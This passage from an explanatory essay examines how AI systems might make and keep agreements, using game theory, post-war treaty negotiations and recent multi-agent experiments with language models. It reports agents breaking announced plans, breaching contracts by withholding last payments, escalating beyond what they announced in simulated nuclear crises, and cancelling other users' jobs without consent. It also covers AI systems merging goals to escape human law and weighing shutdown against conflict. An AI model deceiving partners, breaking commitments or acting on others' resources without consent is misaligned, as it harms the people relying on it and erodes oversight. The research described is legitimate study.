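A strong country could prevent this by letting inspectors count its troops. But the inspectors would also find its weak point, which lies in one of two places. The other country would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

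Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals the secret only to another program that has already bound itself to the agreed behaviour, which here would mean making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point. They prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others punished it, including outcomes with no wasteful war. In 2023 they wrote that the systems of the time lacked these abilities.

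The proof assumes that nobody can fake the evidence. The parties also need to be sure of what happens to the secret afterwards, because a general who has learned where the weak point is cannot forget it, though an AI system perhaps could. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions a system that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives, which would give it an advantage over human negotiators.

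### The race to commit

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also describes binding commitments as "dual-use", since a party that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other now has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

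*The Commitment Races problem* argues that AI systems could have strong reasons to commit before they have thought enough about what to commit to. In its example, two systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for fairness. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable formulas, but they can give very different results. In a simple case, A and B are dividing 100 machines. A can use all of them, but B has work for only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 50 machines each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so A gets about 67 machines and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the second formula and B to the first, their claims add up to 117 machines, and each would be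 sure that the other was trying to bully it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Di Giovanni and Clifton worked, gives a similar warning in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In its example, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something before either can check what the other has done. Each may prefer to stand firm rather than promise to back down if the demands clash, because a party known to back down invites higher demands.

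The Center's researchers hope to make such clashes less destructive. Both systems could keep their demands but agree not to use their worst weapons if those demands prove incompatible. However, each side may ask for more if conflict is less destructive, and the researchers are still working out how to prevent that.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, was more optimistic about superintelligent systems. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap in demands from ending in disaster.

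The ministers had a mild version of this problem in London in 1945, when the appeal to Stalin left Bevin and Molotov bound by conflicting orders. They could try again in December, but an AI system that has rewritten its own code to make a demand permanent may not be able to renegotiate.

### One successor with two goals

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that instead of making a treaty, two AI systems could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then hand over everything they own to it. They would have to inspect the new system only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what program an existing system is running.

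The disputed field shows why this is attractive. The neighbours lost five sacks of grain a year because she could not trust him with her four acres. If they could build a farmer whose only aim was to give him eight sacks and her seven, the deal would no longer depend on a promise that either of them could break.

Dai found a problem with the idea within two months. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one system wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. Neither gets anything from a smaller share. A merged system that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If paperclips had a 51 per cent chance of success and staples 49, it would make only paperclips. The staple maker can foresee this, so it would refuse to merge.

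A coin toss would give each side a fair chance, but the merged system would never toss the coin because it would expect to do slightly better by making paperclips. The original systems could toss it before they built anything, much as Molotov proposed drawing lots for the Italian battleship, but the deal would still depend on the loser going through with it.

Differing beliefs cause trouble too. Dai imagines two systems that find a locked safe. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination and would pay to try it, but they believe in different combinations. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and try neither.

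Averaging the two systems' goals also raises practical difficulties. A neural network may contain no separate formula for its goals. The two systems would also have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, and would probably bargain over the weighting much as they would have over a treaty.

If merging proved easy, it could be bad for people. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that systems able to combine their goals would not need laws among themselves. People could not then count on those laws to protect them.

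### When one side is growing faster

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

Now suppose that A is improving quickly and by next year would win nine times out of ten. War would then be worth only 8 per cent to B, and A would have no reason to offer B much more. B therefore does better by fighting this year, while war is worth 40 per cent to it, even though both would prefer a permanent even split. A recovering Germany posed the same commitment problem for its neighbours, but an AI system might grow much faster than a country.

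A merger at this year's weights would solve the problem, because A would no longer exist separately. Without a merger, the agreement has to bind every later version of A. Tennenholtz's program would treat any update as cheating, while Oesterheld's would tolerate an update that behaved the same way. Neither would stop A from building a second system that had never agreed to anything, so the others would need a way to check what A was building.

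Byrnes faced a political version of this problem when he proposed his treaty to keep Germany disarmed. Even if Stalin had known exactly what Byrnes intended, he could not have known whether Congress would still support the treaty in 1955.

### Bargains between people and AI systems

People could also make agreements with AI systems themselves, ideally while they can still constrain them. Salib and Goldstein argue that the owner's legal power to shut a system down pushes both sides towards conflict, because each does best by striking first, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

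Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare promise of peace would not help, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work by itself. Such a right would benefit an AI system only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

They propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system that developed a cure for a cancer might then earn computing power to use for its own purposes. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. Over time, the expected value of further trade could exceed anything either side could gain by attacking.

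Even with these rights, a side that expected to be attacked would still have reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help here too, by showing that people intend to cooperate. They would not give AI systems rights to self-improvement, reproduction or full privacy, because a system that could improve or copy itself unseen would upset the balance.

The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even a system better than people at every task could gain by hiring them, for example to maintain server farms while it did more valuable work. That is true, but peace requires the trade to be worth more to the system than whatever it could seize, including the land and energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives would fail for an arbitrarily powerful system, which could win while losing almost nothing and would need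 nothing from people.

Their model also treats all AI systems as a single player, so it does not show how a coalition of rivals would behave. Enforceable contracts with people might weaken such a coalition, because each member would have an alternative to staying in it. But these contracts might also hold the coalition together for longer if the same courts would hear disputes between AI systems.

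### What the ministers could have read

The 1946 negotiations over Trieste are the best case for letting each side read the other's intentions, since both sides could probably have accepted an international city ten days before they agreed on one. Molotov had good reason to keep his instructions secret. If Byrnes had seen Stalin's list of fallback positions without revealing his own limits, he could have gone straight to the last one and conceded nothing in return. Programs that disclosed both governments' limits at once, and only if the limits overlapped, could have settled the dispute in an afternoon.

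Being able to read each other's intentions would have helped the ministers less at the London meeting in September 1945. Byrnes and Bevin would have seen from Stalin's secret instructions to Molotov that appealing to Stalin over Molotov's head was useless. They might then have reached the December bargain in Moscow sooner, but only by offering more than they were willing to offer in London.

The human rights clauses failed in a different way. If Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania never meant to let a commission judge them, anyone who could read their intentions would have known this before anyone signed. The Western governments might well have signed anyway, because they wanted the rest of the treaties and because Soviet troops would have stayed in Bulgaria if they had refused. A contract that withheld some benefit until each commission had met would have given the three governments a reason to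 comply, if they valued the benefit more than avoiding judgment.

Germany is the hardest case. If Marshall had known Stalin's intentions, he might have been less afraid that the Soviets wanted Europe to break down, and the talks might have lasted longer. Conditional programs could also have settled the quarrel over who should move first, by opening the zones and starting reparations at the same moment. But they could only have enforced a deal that both sides wanted. If both sides were right to think that they would do better with their own parts of Germany, they would have failed to agree even with full knowledge of each other's intentions, though in fewer than sixty meetings.

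## What experiments with present AI systems show about group agreements

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In these experiments, agents read each other's programs, make promises, sign contracts and vote. They play assigned roles, usually for points that are of no use to them afterwards, so they have no real conflict of goals. Most groups consist of copies of one model, and even rival companies train their models in similar ways. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what agents do when instructed than of what systems with goals of their own would do.

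### Reading a rival's program

Program equilibrium requires each side to understand the other's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

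The researchers then had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting. The agents they told to deceive wrote programs containing feints but did not score much better than their opponents.

This is encouraging for short programs, but one wrong prediction in eight would be a lot for a peace treaty. Neural networks are also far harder to read than short programs.

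### Saying one thing and doing another

Agents that cannot read each other have to rely on each other's announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents through six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its move and then chose its actual move. The researchers ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group twenty times, with ten rounds per run.

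In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill. They get 3 points each if they all order the cheap dish and 2 each if they all order the expensive one. A single diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their announced plans 96.7 per cent of the time in this game, but only 15.3 per cent of the time in one where the reward depended on the lowest effort any member made. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent across the six games, so both models' honesty varied with the game.

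Some agents also became more honest without cooperating more. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 points each. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, against their 2.62. It seemed to take the others' announcements as commitments, and still did after ten rounds.

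Higher stakes may make announcements less reliable. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 per cent of the time. Claude's reliability early in a crisis misled its opponents about what it would do later. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 60 to 70 per cent of Claude's moves were more aggressive than it had announced.

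None of these experiments gives agents a common opponent and then removes it. The closest is probably *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which uses a board game of shifting alliances. In a preliminary count over eight games per model, the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. As a model gained an advantage, it increasingly treated all other players as enemies.

Agents can also be confused about who may release them from a promise. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models tended to drop a promise when anyone in a group chat told them to, even someone other than the person they had promised. An explicit rule helped, as did a record of which promises still stood. A similar question arose in London in 1945, when Molotov and Bevin argued over whether foreign ministers could depart from what their leaders had agreed at Potsdam.

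### The last payment

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested whether models keep written contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played 4,860 games with programmed partners, acting as customers or suppliers in a catering business. Each game simulated eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. One type of partner kept the contract for as long as the model did.

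Against that partner, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. In one game, a Claude supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty was not the main reason.

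The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff. Breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent when the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again. But such an instruction gives the other side only a weak guarantee, because whoever wrote it can delete it.

Holding the last payment in advance, as the Airlock does, would be safer. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such arrangements using six models and four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. They ran every combination of models three times, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions. The table gives the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved:

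| Arrangement | How it works | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, but agents can see their records | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again with a probability of 80% | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents can hand their decision to a program with a published plan | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

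In theory, repetition, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in these games. Contracts probably did best because the experiment's software made the payments automatically, so nobody could withhold one. The ministers of 1945 had no automatic way to enforce their agreements, and a coalition of AI systems would first have to agree on who ran the software. Unequal strength could make agreement harder, since *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* found that agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal.

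Repeated play can sustain cooperation without an enforcer, but only while the players expect to meet again. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, examined how models behave when they know which round is the last, using data from 25 models and 7,668 ten-round sequences. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, far above the 10 to 20 per cent usual among people. Affonso could not tell whether Claude valued cooperation for its own sake or had not considered that no one could punish defection after the last round.

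### A veto with nobody to propose a compromise

Few experiments test voting rules among agents with opposed interests. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares voting with consensus, but its agents work together on one problem. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) has models predict Security Council votes, including vetoes, but does not test whether another voting rule would work better.

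*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity. Three agents each represented a group and tried to get the most points for it. One agent chose a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fixed fallback payoff.

Ali ran two versions of each of twelve games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with GPT-4.1 in all three roles. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left some group worse off than no agreement. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group. Yet every game contained a plan that would have benefited every group.

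A second experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, shows where the agreements went missing. These were the plans in one of its games:

| Plan | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second agent | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the first agent | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second agent vetoed the offer, so all three groups got the points in the bottom row. The vetoed plan had the largest total, so everyone would have gained if the first group could have given the second ten points. The game did not allow such transfers. The foreign ministers had more flexibility in 1946, when they moved reparations from Bulgaria's bill to Italy's.

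In sixty games under unanimity, the agents reached six agreements. When Ali showed the proposing agent how many groups would gain from each plan, they reached 31. Across both sets of games, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and an agent facing a loss vetoed each of the other 83. The veto therefore protected each group as intended, and the deadlock came from poor proposals. Even with the extra information, the proposer did about as well as it would have by choosing plans at random. At Paris, Bidault had kept offering compromises that neither side had proposed, but none of Ali's agents had that role.

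### Putting one agent in charge

Talking to each other does not always help agents either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement twenty times.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

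Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. Clear rules also helped in a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Written instructions on when to book and what information to act on raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

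Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among agents with no conflict. A manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below 1,000 dollars a patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about thirty runs for each way of organising the work.

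With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. Team members kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any file.

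The other programmers had no reason to resist the lead, but a governor of Trieste would have needed the same kind of authority over three armies, whose governments had good reasons to keep him out.

### What more capable systems might change

Some of these failures look like a lack of skill. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agents could not reliably agree on a number even when none of them cared which number they chose, and that larger groups did worse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that groups can reach such agreements using known algorithms, even if a limited number of members are faulty or hostile. A more capable agent could use one of these algorithms, and would probably also spot the compromises that Ali's proposer missed.

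Greater capability does not reliably solve the problem, though. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, but the smallest when Srinivasan and colleagues had the same models build a news recommender.

Better reasoning could also make agents less cooperative near the end of an agreement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no last-round drop in cooperation among smaller models, and suggests that models gain the ability to reason backwards from the end as they get larger. If so, Claude's cooperation in the last round could easily disappear in a later model.

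Tewolde and colleagues simulated a related pressure by letting users gradually switch to whichever models scored best. The agents' share of the possible gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent when no arrangement supported cooperation, but rose from 59 to 99 per cent when they interacted repeatedly. If greater capability has a similar effect, AI systems will become better at keeping self-enforcing agreements and quicker to break other agreements.

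A new model may also behave differently from the one that made the agreement. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations. Anyone who had made an agreement with one of these models would have had to reassess its successor.
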